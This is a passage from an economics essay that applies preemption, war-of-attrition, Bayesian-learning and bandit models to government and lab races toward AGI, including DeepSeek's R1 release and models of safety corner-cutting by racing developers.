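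The fear-of-missing-out result depends on another assumption that suits commercial products better than catastrophes. When both firms deploy, each serves half of the customers and so bears only half of the first-period loss. A second deployment therefore reduces the first firm's loss. But if either system could cause a disaster on its own, a second one would add to the danger.

Both firms also share an estimate of the risk. Suppose instead, in the independent case, that one of them thinks $\lambda$ is 52%. By its estimate the loss is 0.04 and the gain is 0.09, so it deploys regardless of what its rival does. The other firm still thinks $\lambda$ is 55% and would prefer that both waited, but it also deploys once it knows what its rival believes. A disagreement of three percentage points therefore makes a race certain, whereas both firms might have waited if they had agreed on 55%.

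### Outlasting the rival

In a preemption game, waiting is attractive until the rival gets close, whereas in a war of attrition it costs money. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) credits the war of attrition to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists have since applied it to price wars and bargaining.

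Suppose North and South each pay 1 a year to stay in, and whoever is left when the other quits takes the prize. North values the prize at 20 and South at 5, and both know this. The textbook solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player quits at a random time. A player will randomise only if staying a little longer is worth exactly what it costs. Over a short time $dt$, North pays $dt$ and wins 20 if South quits, so South's quitting rate $q_S$ must satisfy

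$$20\,q_S\,dt = dt$$

This gives $q_S = 1/20$. The same condition for South gives North a quitting rate of $1/5$. The believer therefore quits at four times the sceptic's rate and loses 80% of the time. The contest lasts four years on average, so each side spends 4 on average, which equals its probability of winning times the value it places on the prize.

South quits less often when North has more to win, which is the reverse of what one would expect. The reason is that each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between staying and quitting. North has a lot to win, so it would want to stay forever unless South quit only rarely. If North's valuation doubled to 40, South would quit half as often and North would behave exactly as before. This result is a poor basis for advising a real government.

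The game also has simpler equilibria. If North will never quit, South should leave at once, and if South leaves at once, North loses nothing by planning never to quit. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the sceptic can also drive the believer out. Hendricks and colleagues show that asymmetric equilibria without randomising always exist, while mixed ones require further conditions. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, by Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, adds random changes in what the players earn while fighting and gives them different payoffs from quitting. Even small changes of this kind eliminate the mixed equilibria, at least among strategies that depend only on current conditions. The backward prediction is therefore fragile, but ruling it out still leaves open which rival quits.

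### A small chance of never quitting

One way to choose between the remaining equilibria is to suppose that each player might be committed to staying forever. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson show in *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”* that adding an "irrational" strategy of this sort can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

In the example, suppose each side thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never quit. At the textbook rates, the chance that North is still in the race after $t$ years is $e^{-t/5}$, which falls to 1% after about 23 years. Any ordinary North would have quit by then. If North is still in, South can be sure that North will never quit, so South should leave. South would take 92 years to prove the same thing about itself. An ordinary South therefore can't keep to the textbook rate, because it would have no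 reason to stay after year 23.

For both sides to reach that point together, South must sometimes quit at the very start. If $s$ is the chance that it does not, then

$$s\,e^{-23/20} = 0.01$$

so $s$ is about 3%, and South leaves at once 97% of the time. In general, if each side has a chance $\varepsilon$ of never quitting, $s$ equals $\varepsilon$ raised to the power $1-V_S/V_N$, which is $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ here. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, South leaves at once more than 99% of the time. North's high quitting rate, which made it look weak, now works in its favour, since a player that would normally quit quickly soon proves its commitment by staying.

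With North's chance of never quitting still at 1%, South could reverse the outcome if North put South's chance of never quitting above about 32%. A player that never quits can be rational. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) cites a 1986 model by Fudenberg and Tirole in which a firm in a declining industry may stay because it can remain profitable even with a competitor. A government that doubts AGI is near could be in the same position if its AI programme pays for itself through ordinary industrial uses. It would then have no reason to quit, and a rival that believes AGI is near would waste money trying to outlast it.

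### When nobody knows the other's prize

The quitting rates above assume that each side knows what the other thinks the prize is worth. If these valuations are private, the natural order can return. Suppose each side thinks the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with valuation $v$ stays for at most

$$-v-25\ln\left(1-\frac{v}{25}\right)$$

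years. South, at 5, quits after about seven months. North, at 20, would have stayed for 20 years but needs only those seven months to win.

That result relies on the two sides having the same reputation. Myatt lets observers expect one player to value the prize more than the other, and again adds a small chance that a player can't quit. As that chance shrinks to zero, the player expected to value the prize less almost always quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more. If the chance isn't tiny, that player quits quickly but not immediately, and players with nearly equal reputations do fight.

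A believer whom everyone takes for a sceptic would lose without a fight, and a sceptic has good reason to pose as a believer. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) compares players by how likely each seems to have a very high valuation, and greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. Secrecy thus helps a government that wants to outlast its rival, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model a country could make peace possible by making its preferences public.

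Economists have not settled how widely these selection methods work. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) finds that adding players who never quit selects a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much anyone could value the prize. Without a limit, many equilibria remain. Myatt's earlier version with a deadline selects one equilibrium even with no upper limit, so the result depends on the method the modeller chooses. An upper limit is awkward to assume for AGI, since some of the people in the race talk as if the prize had none.

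### Which decisions fit which game

A preemption game suits a decision that is hard to reverse and would go better with more time, such as releasing a powerful model or giving an AI system control of weapons. An analyst using one needs to estimate the date when each side would first prefer leading to following, and what each side thinks the other's date is. Tan's version fits when a failure would harm everyone equally. Choi and colleagues' version fits commercial releases that a company can withdraw and its competitors can learn from.

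The war of attrition model suits contests that are won by outlasting a rival, such as a price war between AI companies that are losing money on every customer. Myatt lists labour negotiations and battles over technical standards among its uses. Talks between two governments on limiting AI could also fit the model if delay hurts both and each waits for the other to concede first.

The race to build AGI fits the attrition model less well. If South abandons its programme, North still has to make the breakthrough. South's exit is therefore worth only the improvement in North's prospects, and the formula for quitting rates should use that value instead of the whole prize. South may also quit for reasons unrelated to North's staying power, such as years of failed research that persuade it the breakthrough is further away than it thought. In the patent race modelled by Fudenberg and colleagues,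 the follower quit at once, so the leader did not have to outlast it.

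## Updating beliefs from a rival's visible progress

When years of research fail, both governments usually see much of the evidence, but they may draw different conclusions from it. Suppose a breakthrough may be impossible. North, the believer, puts the chance that it is possible at 0.8, and South, the sceptic, puts it at 0.2. If it is possible, the two programmes together will produce it at a hazard rate of 0.3 a year.

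The chance of seeing $t$ years without success is $e^{-0.3t}$ if the breakthrough is possible and 1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns a starting belief $p$ into

$$p_t=\frac{p\,e^{-0.3t}}{p\,e^{-0.3t}+(1-p)}$$

After five years without success, North's 0.8 has fallen to 0.47 and South's 0.2 to 0.05.

The formula is simpler in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

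$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=e^{-0.3t}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Evidence multiplies the odds that the breakthrough is possible by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the breakthrough is possible divided by its probability if it isn't. North starts with odds of 4 and South with odds of 1/4.

| Evidence both sides see | Likelihood ratio | North's belief | South's belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
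| None yet | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A milestone three times likelier if the goal is possible | 3 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Five years without success | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Ten years without success | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

North's odds are sixteen times South's in every row because shared evidence multiplies both by the same number, which preserves the ratio between their prior odds. The evidence moves both governments' beliefs in the same direction. Their probabilities get closer as evidence accumulates, since both approach 0 or both approach 1, but only conclusive evidence, such as the breakthrough itself, ends the disagreement.

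The probabilities can also move apart before they converge. When one government's odds are 16 times the other's, the gap between their probabilities is widest at 0.8 and 0.2, where the example starts. If North had started at 0.95 and South at 0.54, five quiet years would have taken them to 0.81 and 0.21. One government would then look like a believer and the other like a sceptic, although both began as optimists and read the same evidence in the same way.

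All this assumes that the rivals agree on how fast success should come if it is possible. If North expected a joint hazard of only 0.05 a year, five quiet years would lower its belief only from 0.80 to 0.76, and the ratio of North's odds to its rival's would grow from 16 to 56. Expecting a long timeline makes the belief hard to refute, so its survival is weak evidence for it.

### How long each side keeps trying

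These beliefs determine when each side gives up. Suppose each programme contributes 0.15 to the hazard rate and costs 1.5 a year, the winner gets 100, and a government gets nothing if it loses or if nobody succeeds. Working for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$0.15\times 100\times p_t > 1.5$$

so each government quits when its belief falls to 0.1. South gets there after 2.7 years. North still puts the chance at 0.64 at that point, and once it is alone its belief falls half as fast, because only one programme is failing instead of two. It carries on for another 18.5 years.

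In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) let firms adjust their spending as well as quit. Firms that share an unknown hazard rate grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, so they invest less and may leave. For given beliefs, extra competitors tend to make each firm invest more. But extra competitors also change how fast beliefs evolve, because ten years of failure by many firms gives everybody more reason to stop than ten years of failure by one. Malueg and Tsutsui therefore cannot say in general whether a more crowded race has higher spending at a given date.

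### A rival's milestone

A rival's visible success is harder to interpret than its silence. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies a race in which firms don't know how hard the project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the firm learns that it is behind, which always lowers its chance of winning. It may also learn that the project is easier than it feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" The firm's response depends on which effect is larger. Choi suggests that this may also help explain why firms shelve innovations, since revealing a success would show rivals that success is possible.

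Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, call these the competition effect and the encouragement effect, and their model makes it possible to compare them. The project has two stages. The first may be impossible, but if it is possible, a player working at full effort completes it at a hazard rate $\lambda$. The second is then certainly possible, and each player completes it at a rate $\mu$. Effort costs $c$ a year, the discount rate is $r$, and whoever finishes the second stage first gets $R$. Once one player has publicly completed the first stage, the other keeps working if

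$$\lambda\,\frac{\mu R-c}{2\mu+r}\ge c$$

The fraction is the value of catching up, so the left side is the expected gain from a year's effort. With $\lambda = 0.15$, $\mu = 0.1$, $r = 0.05$ and $c = 1.5$, the follower stays in the race only if the prize is at least 40.

The two cases below apply these formulas to governments with different doubts. Gains are per year of effort, and a government works if its gain exceeds the cost of 1.5.

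| South's view | Gain before North's milestone | Gain after it | What South does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 100, 20% chance that it is possible | 1.4 | 5.1 | Joins the race |
| Prize of 35, 90% chance that it is possible | 1.8 | 1.2 | Drops out |

North and South value the prize equally in each row. In the first row, North works on stage one because it is more confident than South that the goal is possible. Completing that stage is worth 45 to South if it gets there first and 34 if it catches up. But North's milestone also raises South's estimate of its own yearly chance of completing the stage from 3% to 15%, which matters far more than the drop in value. In the second row, South was already almost certain that the goal was reachable, so it mainly learns that it is behind.

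These comparisons suggest a general condition, which is an extension of the published model. Let $W_1$ be what South's next breakthrough is worth while the sides are level, and $W_2$ what it is worth if it only draws South level. If the milestone raises South's belief from $p$ to $p'$, it raises the gain from effort when

$$\frac{p'}{p}>\frac{W_1}{W_2}$$

With a prize of 100, the right side is 1.33. The milestone in the first table multiplied the sceptic's belief by 2.14 and would have multiplied the believer's by only 1.15, so if the rival achieved it, the sceptic would be encouraged and the believer discouraged. A player who starts at 0.8 can multiply its belief by at most 1.25, so a believer learns little from a rival's success except that it has fallen behind.

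A sceptic's response to a rival's milestone also depends on what it doubts. A sceptic who doubts that AGI is possible, or expects it late, may speed up. The milestone gives no such reason to hurry to one who thinks winning is worth little, because it is evidence about whether and when AGI can be built, not about the value of winning.

A rival's visible progress does not always discourage the player that is behind. The discouragement is strong in the model of Bimpikis and colleagues because a player's chances depend only on its current stage and effort. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets past research add to a firm's knowledge and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

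### Watching instead of working

If a rival's research can show whether the goal is reachable, South may prefer to leave that research to the rival. Economists study this temptation with bandit models, named after slot machines. In a two-armed bandit, a player divides its effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may return much more or nothing.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to several players who can learn from each other's attempts. Information then becomes a public good, so each player has a reason to free-ride. But they also found that a player may experiment more today because good results would persuade the others to experiment sooner, and it would learn from what they found.

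Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) solve a simpler version exactly in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their players see all of each other's actions and results. The risky option pays out at random times if it is good and never pays out if it is bad. In one of their examples, health authorities decide how many patients should get a new drug. A success in one place leads all of them to adopt it, while a lack of success makes them all more pessimistic.

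Suppose the discount rate is 5%, the safe option pays 1 a year, and the risky one, if good, pays an average of 2 a year, with payouts arriving at a rate of 0.15 a year. A player who cared only about the present would abandon the risky option once its chance of being good fell below 50%. A patient player on its own would keep trying it until the chance fell below 20%, because a discovery would be useful for years. Two players who cooperated would continue until it fell below 12.5%, because both could use the discovery.

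Two players who don't cooperate stop when their belief falls to 20%, the same point at which each would stop alone. Keller and colleagues prove this for their symmetric equilibrium, and for all equilibria in which each player puts all its effort into one option at a time and switches only finitely often. If the players start at 50%, they do a combined 9.2 years of full-time research before giving up, compared with 13 if they cooperated. One player alone would also do 9.2 years, so having a partner reduces each player's share without increasing the total.

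The encouragement effect requires that a player's research make others more likely to experiment later, and that their later experiments be useful to that player. It disappears in this model because a player can encourage the others only by succeeding, and after one success there is nothing left to learn. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) let payouts arrive at either a high or a low rate, so one success isn't conclusive and the encouragement effect returns.

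Free-riding also depends on how players can respond to each other. These models usually restrict players to strategies that depend only on current beliefs about the risky option. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, relax that restriction and find that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs include continuous random noise. They conclude that the usual trade-offs come from the restriction on strategies rather than the bandit problem itself.

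A winner-take-all prize removes most of the reason to wait. The health authority that lets another test the drug can still prescribe it, but a government that lets its rival build AGI first may get nothing. How much it would get is the loser's payoff, $B$, and free-riding returns as $B$ rises. Suppose everybody knows that the goal is possible, the winner gets $A$, and nobody gets anything until someone succeeds. If North's hazard rate is $h$ and South's would be $\lambda$, working beats waiting for South when

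$$\lambda\left(A-\frac{h}{h+r}B\right)>c$$

The fraction discounts the loser's payoff for the time North will take to succeed. If both hazard rates are 0.15, the discount rate is 5%, $A$ is 100 and research costs 6 a year, South works only if $B$ is below 80. The sceptic who expects a soft landing can save the cost of research and still share in the result, so it has a reason not to work that the other sceptics lack.

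*Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) studies a winner-take-all race with private information and contrasts it with bandit models. Players in bandit models free-ride, so they invest less than would be best for them jointly, whereas firms in the race invest more. Which description fits AGI depends on how quickly the benefits would spread and whether the leader would let them spread.

### When progress is secret

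Rival laboratories rarely show each other all their progress. With the earlier stage rates of 0.15 and 0.1, suppose that both governments work at full effort but announce only the completion of the whole project. After five years with no progress of its own and no announcement from South, North puts the chance that the goal is possible at 0.62. If milestones were public, North would put it at 0.47, because South's silence would mean that South had made no progress either.

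Secrecy creates another worry. If the goal is possible, North must put a 46% chance on South having already completed the first stage. As Bimpikis and colleagues point out, players who know that a goal is reachable can get discouraged by silence alone, since they suspect that somebody else is ahead. (This tension gives a contest organiser a reason to delay announcements and not simply to publish or hide everything.)

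A government can also be wrong about its position in the other direction. Bai notes that a company may miss a competitor's breakthrough and fall behind without noticing. It may also miss a competitor's silent exit and keep racing alone, possibly towards something the competitor has already found to be infeasible.

Secrecy about results can increase research. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see each other's actions but not each other's results. A player can keep experimenting to suggest that it has succeeded, which persuades the other to experiment too. In that model, private results always lead to more experimentation than public ones, and sometimes to too much. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a rival's spending as evidence that its research is going well.

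### Reading persistence and exit

Even when results are secret, a government can usually see whether its rival is still trying. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study a winner-take-all race in which each firm receives one private signal of the project's promise at the start. After that, it sees only whether the other firm has quit or won. Firms with better signals stay longer, so a firm becomes more optimistic about the project as its rival persists and less optimistic if the rival quits.

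In the war of attrition, by contrast, a rival's decision to stay is bad news for a firm because it lowers the firm's chance of outlasting the rival. In a research race, a firm can have reason to stay even if its rival does too, since either can make the discovery while both are still working.

While its rival stays in the race, a firm assumes that the rival's signal was good enough to justify staying. When the rival quits, the firm learns how weak that signal was. If the firm was itself close to quitting, it leaves immediately and regrets having stayed so long. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. They also describe a quitter's curse, in which the firm that leaves first sees its better-informed rival carry on and realises that it left too soon.

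Two firms can therefore quit almost together even if their costs and potential gains differ greatly. If their signals were public, they would almost always quit at different times. Moscarini and Squintani propose near-simultaneous exit as a simple test for private information, and cite the "fifth generation" computer programmes that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European consortium started in the 1980s and abandoned around the start of the 1990s. The example is suggestive at best, because by their own account the few machines that the programmes produced were commercial failures, and those failures were public.

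The test helps separate the two kinds of disagreement between North and South. If they hold different private evidence, South's exit should make North less confident. North learns nothing about the project from South's exit if they only started from different priors, and it may continue for many years, as it did in the example above. A follower that quits just after its rival, with no bad public news to explain it, is acting as if it thought the rival had private evidence.

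### Why the better-informed player can lose

Suppose both sides start with a belief of 50%, North's private assessment is right 80% of the time and South's is right 70% of the time. The costs, hazard rates and prize are the same as in the single-breakthrough race, so a player quits when its belief falls to 10%. Awaya and Krishna show that there is an equilibrium in which South does better, even though North is better informed. When the gap in information is large enough, this is the only equilibrium outcome.

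If North's assessment was discouraging, North quits after 2.7 years. South would not reveal its own assessment until year 9.1, which is too long for North to wait for weak evidence. South can learn North's more reliable assessment much sooner, by seeing whether North is still in the race after year 2.7.

Suppose South's own assessment was also discouraging. Just before that date, South puts the chance of success at 16%. This estimate rises to 43% if North stays and falls to 5% if North quits, in which case South quits immediately too. If South's assessment was encouraging, South carries on alone after North quits, until about year 8.4. If South quits first, in year 9.1, North follows immediately, so North never carries on alone.

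In this example, if the goal is possible, South wins about 48% of the time and North about 44%. These figures come from applying the published equilibrium to invented numbers. North wins less often because its information is so good that learning from South doesn't seem worth the cost. Awaya and Krishna find that each firm still gains from improving its own information. If neither side could see the other quit, the better-informed side would have the higher payoff.

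To an outsider, South would look overconfident because it continues after a better-informed rival has given up, though sometimes it succeeds. Awaya and Krishna offer this as a rational explanation of what observers might call the delusions of entrepreneurs. Persistence alone is therefore not enough to infer different priors, because a player with private evidence can behave the same way. But the result requires that firms can't re-enter after quitting, and a government that pauses its programme can usually restart it.

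A rival's success can also reveal something about the prize. *Fighting for Lemons* considers contests with several stages in which the prize is worth the same to both sides and each has private information about its value. Losing a stage is discouraging, but it also suggests that the rival thinks the prize is valuable, which can offset the discouragement. This offsetting effect would not apply to governments whose disagreement about the value of AGI comes from different goals or starting assumptions.

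### Hidden dead ends

Failures are even easier to hide than successes. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that begin on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe one with a smaller reward. An answer on the risky line arrives at the same rate whether it is good or bad. A success is public, but a firm that hits a dead end switches secretly, because it gains if its rival wastes time on the risky line.

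As long as the firm sees nothing from its rival, its belief that the risky line is good falls from $p$ to

$$\frac{p}{1+(1-p)\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rival's rate of discovery. At a rate of 0.15, five years of silence take North from 0.80 to 0.70 and South from 0.20 to 0.13. (Their odds are still in a ratio of 16.) The firm learns nothing from its own lack of results, since it was equally likely to have found a good or a bad answer by then. It learns from the rival's silence because the rival would have published a success but hidden a failure.

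If both firms would leave the risky line of research only after learning whether it works, a rival's success on the safe line is the worst news for the other firm, because it shows that the rival had already found the risky line to be a dead end. A government that celebrated because its rival had settled for a modest application of AI could be overlooking evidence that a more ambitious one won't work.

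Akcigit and Liu identify two kinds of waste. Firms keep working on lines that a rival has already found to be useless. The firm with the slower rate of discovery may also abandon a good line too early, because it mistakes its faster rival's lack of news for a hidden failure. Sharing what they knew would prevent both, but even a small reward on the safe line is enough to stop firms from sharing.

The mechanism plausibly applies to AI laboratories, which try many training methods and have little commercial reason to announce the ones that fail. An outsider who counts only published results sees every laboratory's successes but almost none of their failures, and would overestimate how easy progress is if they treated that record as complete. The opposite mistake is to treat a laboratory's silence about a method as proof that the method failed, when the laboratory may be keeping a success secret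 until it has a product.

### What DeepSeek's R1 revealed

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and described how it had trained it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

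In terms of the models, the release was evidence on at least three questions, and stronger evidence on some than on others, although commentators often treated it as one piece of news about "the AI race".

R1 added little to what o1 had already shown about the feasibility of reasoning models, except that another company could reproduce the result within months. It was even weaker evidence about whether AGI is possible. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20% and thinks a release like R1 is 1.2 times as likely if AGI is that close. The sceptic should then raise that estimate only to 23%. If the same sceptic also saw a 20% chance that a Chinese company could stay within months of the American frontier, and thought the release ten times as likely if one could, that estimate should rise to 71%. The likelihood ratios are invented, but they show how one event can justify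 revising beliefs about the competitors much more than beliefs about the prize.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understated the cost of catching up from nothing. In the race models, cheaper research lowers the belief at which a player should quit, and a published method lowers it for both sides. R1's release could therefore have encouraged spending, even though investors first reacted by selling shares in Nvidia, which supplies the chips. DeepSeek had published the V3 figure in December, about a month before Nvidia's share price fell, so the fall is a poor measure of what anybody had just learned about costs.

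The news about relative position was stronger. For American companies, R1 brought hardly any of the discouragement that a rival's milestone usually does, because it showed a follower catching up, not overtaking them. In many race models, a leader works harder when the gap narrows. For Chinese officials, R1 was evidence of their own side's ability, which can make an underdog spend more. Both reactions would increase effort even if nobody changed their mind about when AGI will arrive or what it is worth.

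A release is incomplete evidence even of a rival's position in the race, because it shows only what the company has chosen to deploy. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival sees a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, and a longer lag lets the firm build a larger lead before the rival can respond. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1 could not show how far either company's unreleased models were ahead of those releases.

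## Adding a safety choice: does disagreement raise or lower corner-cutting?

A developer that has fallen behind can try to catch up by spending more or by cutting corners, which means giving up safety work to go faster and accepting a higher chance of disaster. The two-choice race included corner-cutting in a single decision to accelerate. If players can instead choose how much safety to give up, a modeller can ask whether rivals who disagree about the prize take more risks than rivals who agree.

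### Capability minus safety

Much of this research starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because the other teams never finish.

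A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call $e$ enmity. It equals the prize divided by the gap in payoff between a safe win and a disaster, so a team with an enmity of 0.8 regards a rival's safe win as 80% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all choose the same $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. A win is worth $s$ to it and a loss $(1-e)s$, so each extra win is worth $es$. In return, disaster becomes more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of races that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

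$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With $\mu$ at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so the safety it gives up seldom matters, but giving it up still improves the team's odds of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

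The parameter $\mu$ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If $\mu$ is 2 instead of 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 take no risks at all. If it is close to 0, the slightest cut in safety can decide the race and nobody takes precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. (What the teams know about each other's capabilities also affects how much risk they take.)

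Sharing the winnings would reduce enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the pledge covers half the profits and firms value a donated dollar at 80% of one they keep, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.44 under their formula. The risk then falls from 37.5% to zero with two teams, and from 75% to 55% with five. However, the pledge has to hold after a firm wins, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner may then be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

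### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

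They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for the firm that gets there. Below that number, the expected payoff is positive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI is safe, and everyone loses 200 if it causes doom. At a 30% risk of doom, winning is worth 10 on average. If extra firms push the risk to 40%, winning is worth −20 on average, but losing is worth −80, so every firm still wants to win. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part.

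This is the same trap as Tan's "suicide region", but here the number of competitors helps determine whether firms are in it. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because developers can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom when there are few firms.

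Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company could credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors would slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In his model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. When one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry's risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound everyone.

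Gan also tries to separate two reasons that laboratories race. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If the contest for the prize is removed first, that closes more than 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

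These percentages are illustrative, as Gan says. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The contest's large role is partly a result of this method. Still, if the contest matters even half as much as he calculates, rivals' beliefs about the prize should have a large effect on safety.

### Waiting until the technology is safe

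In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety slows a player down. A country may also have a working technology that it doesn't yet understand well enough to use safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models this second problem with two states whose knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More capable versions are more likely to win, but a version close to the limit of a state's knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, deployment no longer risks a disaster.

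A disaster costs each state 1 and losing costs $e$, which is below 1. Suppose both states are at the second level. If both wait for the third, each has an even chance of losing, at an expected cost of $e/2$. Now suppose that deploying a modest version would end the race 20% of the time, including a 1% chance of disaster. One attempt saves a state $e/2$ in a fifth of cases and adds a 1% risk of losing 1, so it is worthwhile when

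$$0.2\times\frac{e}{2}>0.01$$

A state with an enmity above 0.1 will therefore deploy too early even if its rival is waiting.

Making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example by Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is 0.3, states that have not yet mastered the technology never use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, they always use it. Each attempt is safer, but the states make more of them, so the overall risk can rise. Once they are using the most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

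Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning with its current technology, it gambles on a technology it barely understands. Catching up would let it get the same performance with less risk. If enmity is low or its technology is too weak, the trailing state holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous.

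Both states have the same enmity in this model. If their enmities differed, corner-cutting would depend on which one was behind. A believer that falls behind because it can't buy enough chips has a much stronger reason to gamble than a sceptic that falls behind because it never cared much about winning.

### Corner-cutting as effort

If "effort" in the Tullock contest stands for corner-cutting, the model can show how disagreement affects it. Each unit improves a player's odds of winning but adds 1 unit of expected harm to that player, for example through accidents in its own laboratories. The equilibrium formulas stay the same. This illustration is not a published result. Its last column weights each side's corner-cutting by its chance of winning.

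| Prizes (North, South) | North's corner-cutting | South's | Total | Winner's, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 160, 40 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 32 | 21.8 |
| 400, 100 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 54.4 |

In this model, disagreement lowers corner-cutting if the average belief stays the same, but a stronger belief on one side raises it. If the two sides' beliefs move from 100 each to 160 and 40, total corner-cutting falls by more than a third and the winner's by about an eighth. If North's belief rises to 400 while South's stays at 100, both total corner-cutting and the winner's rise sharply. People who worry that the American government is becoming more convinced of AGI's importance than the Chinese government are describing something like the second case, so the reassuring result from the first doesn't apply.

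Even the reassuring result is weak. Write the prizes as $m(1+g)$ and $m(1-g)$, so that $m$ is the average and $g$ measures the disagreement. Then

$$\text{total}=\frac{m}{2}\,(1-g^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{winner's average}=\frac{m}{4}\,(1-g^4)$$

With prizes of 120 and 80, $g$ is 0.2. The total falls by 4% and the winner's average by less than 0.2%. The sceptic cuts fewer corners, but the believer cuts more and wins more often, so the effects almost cancel.

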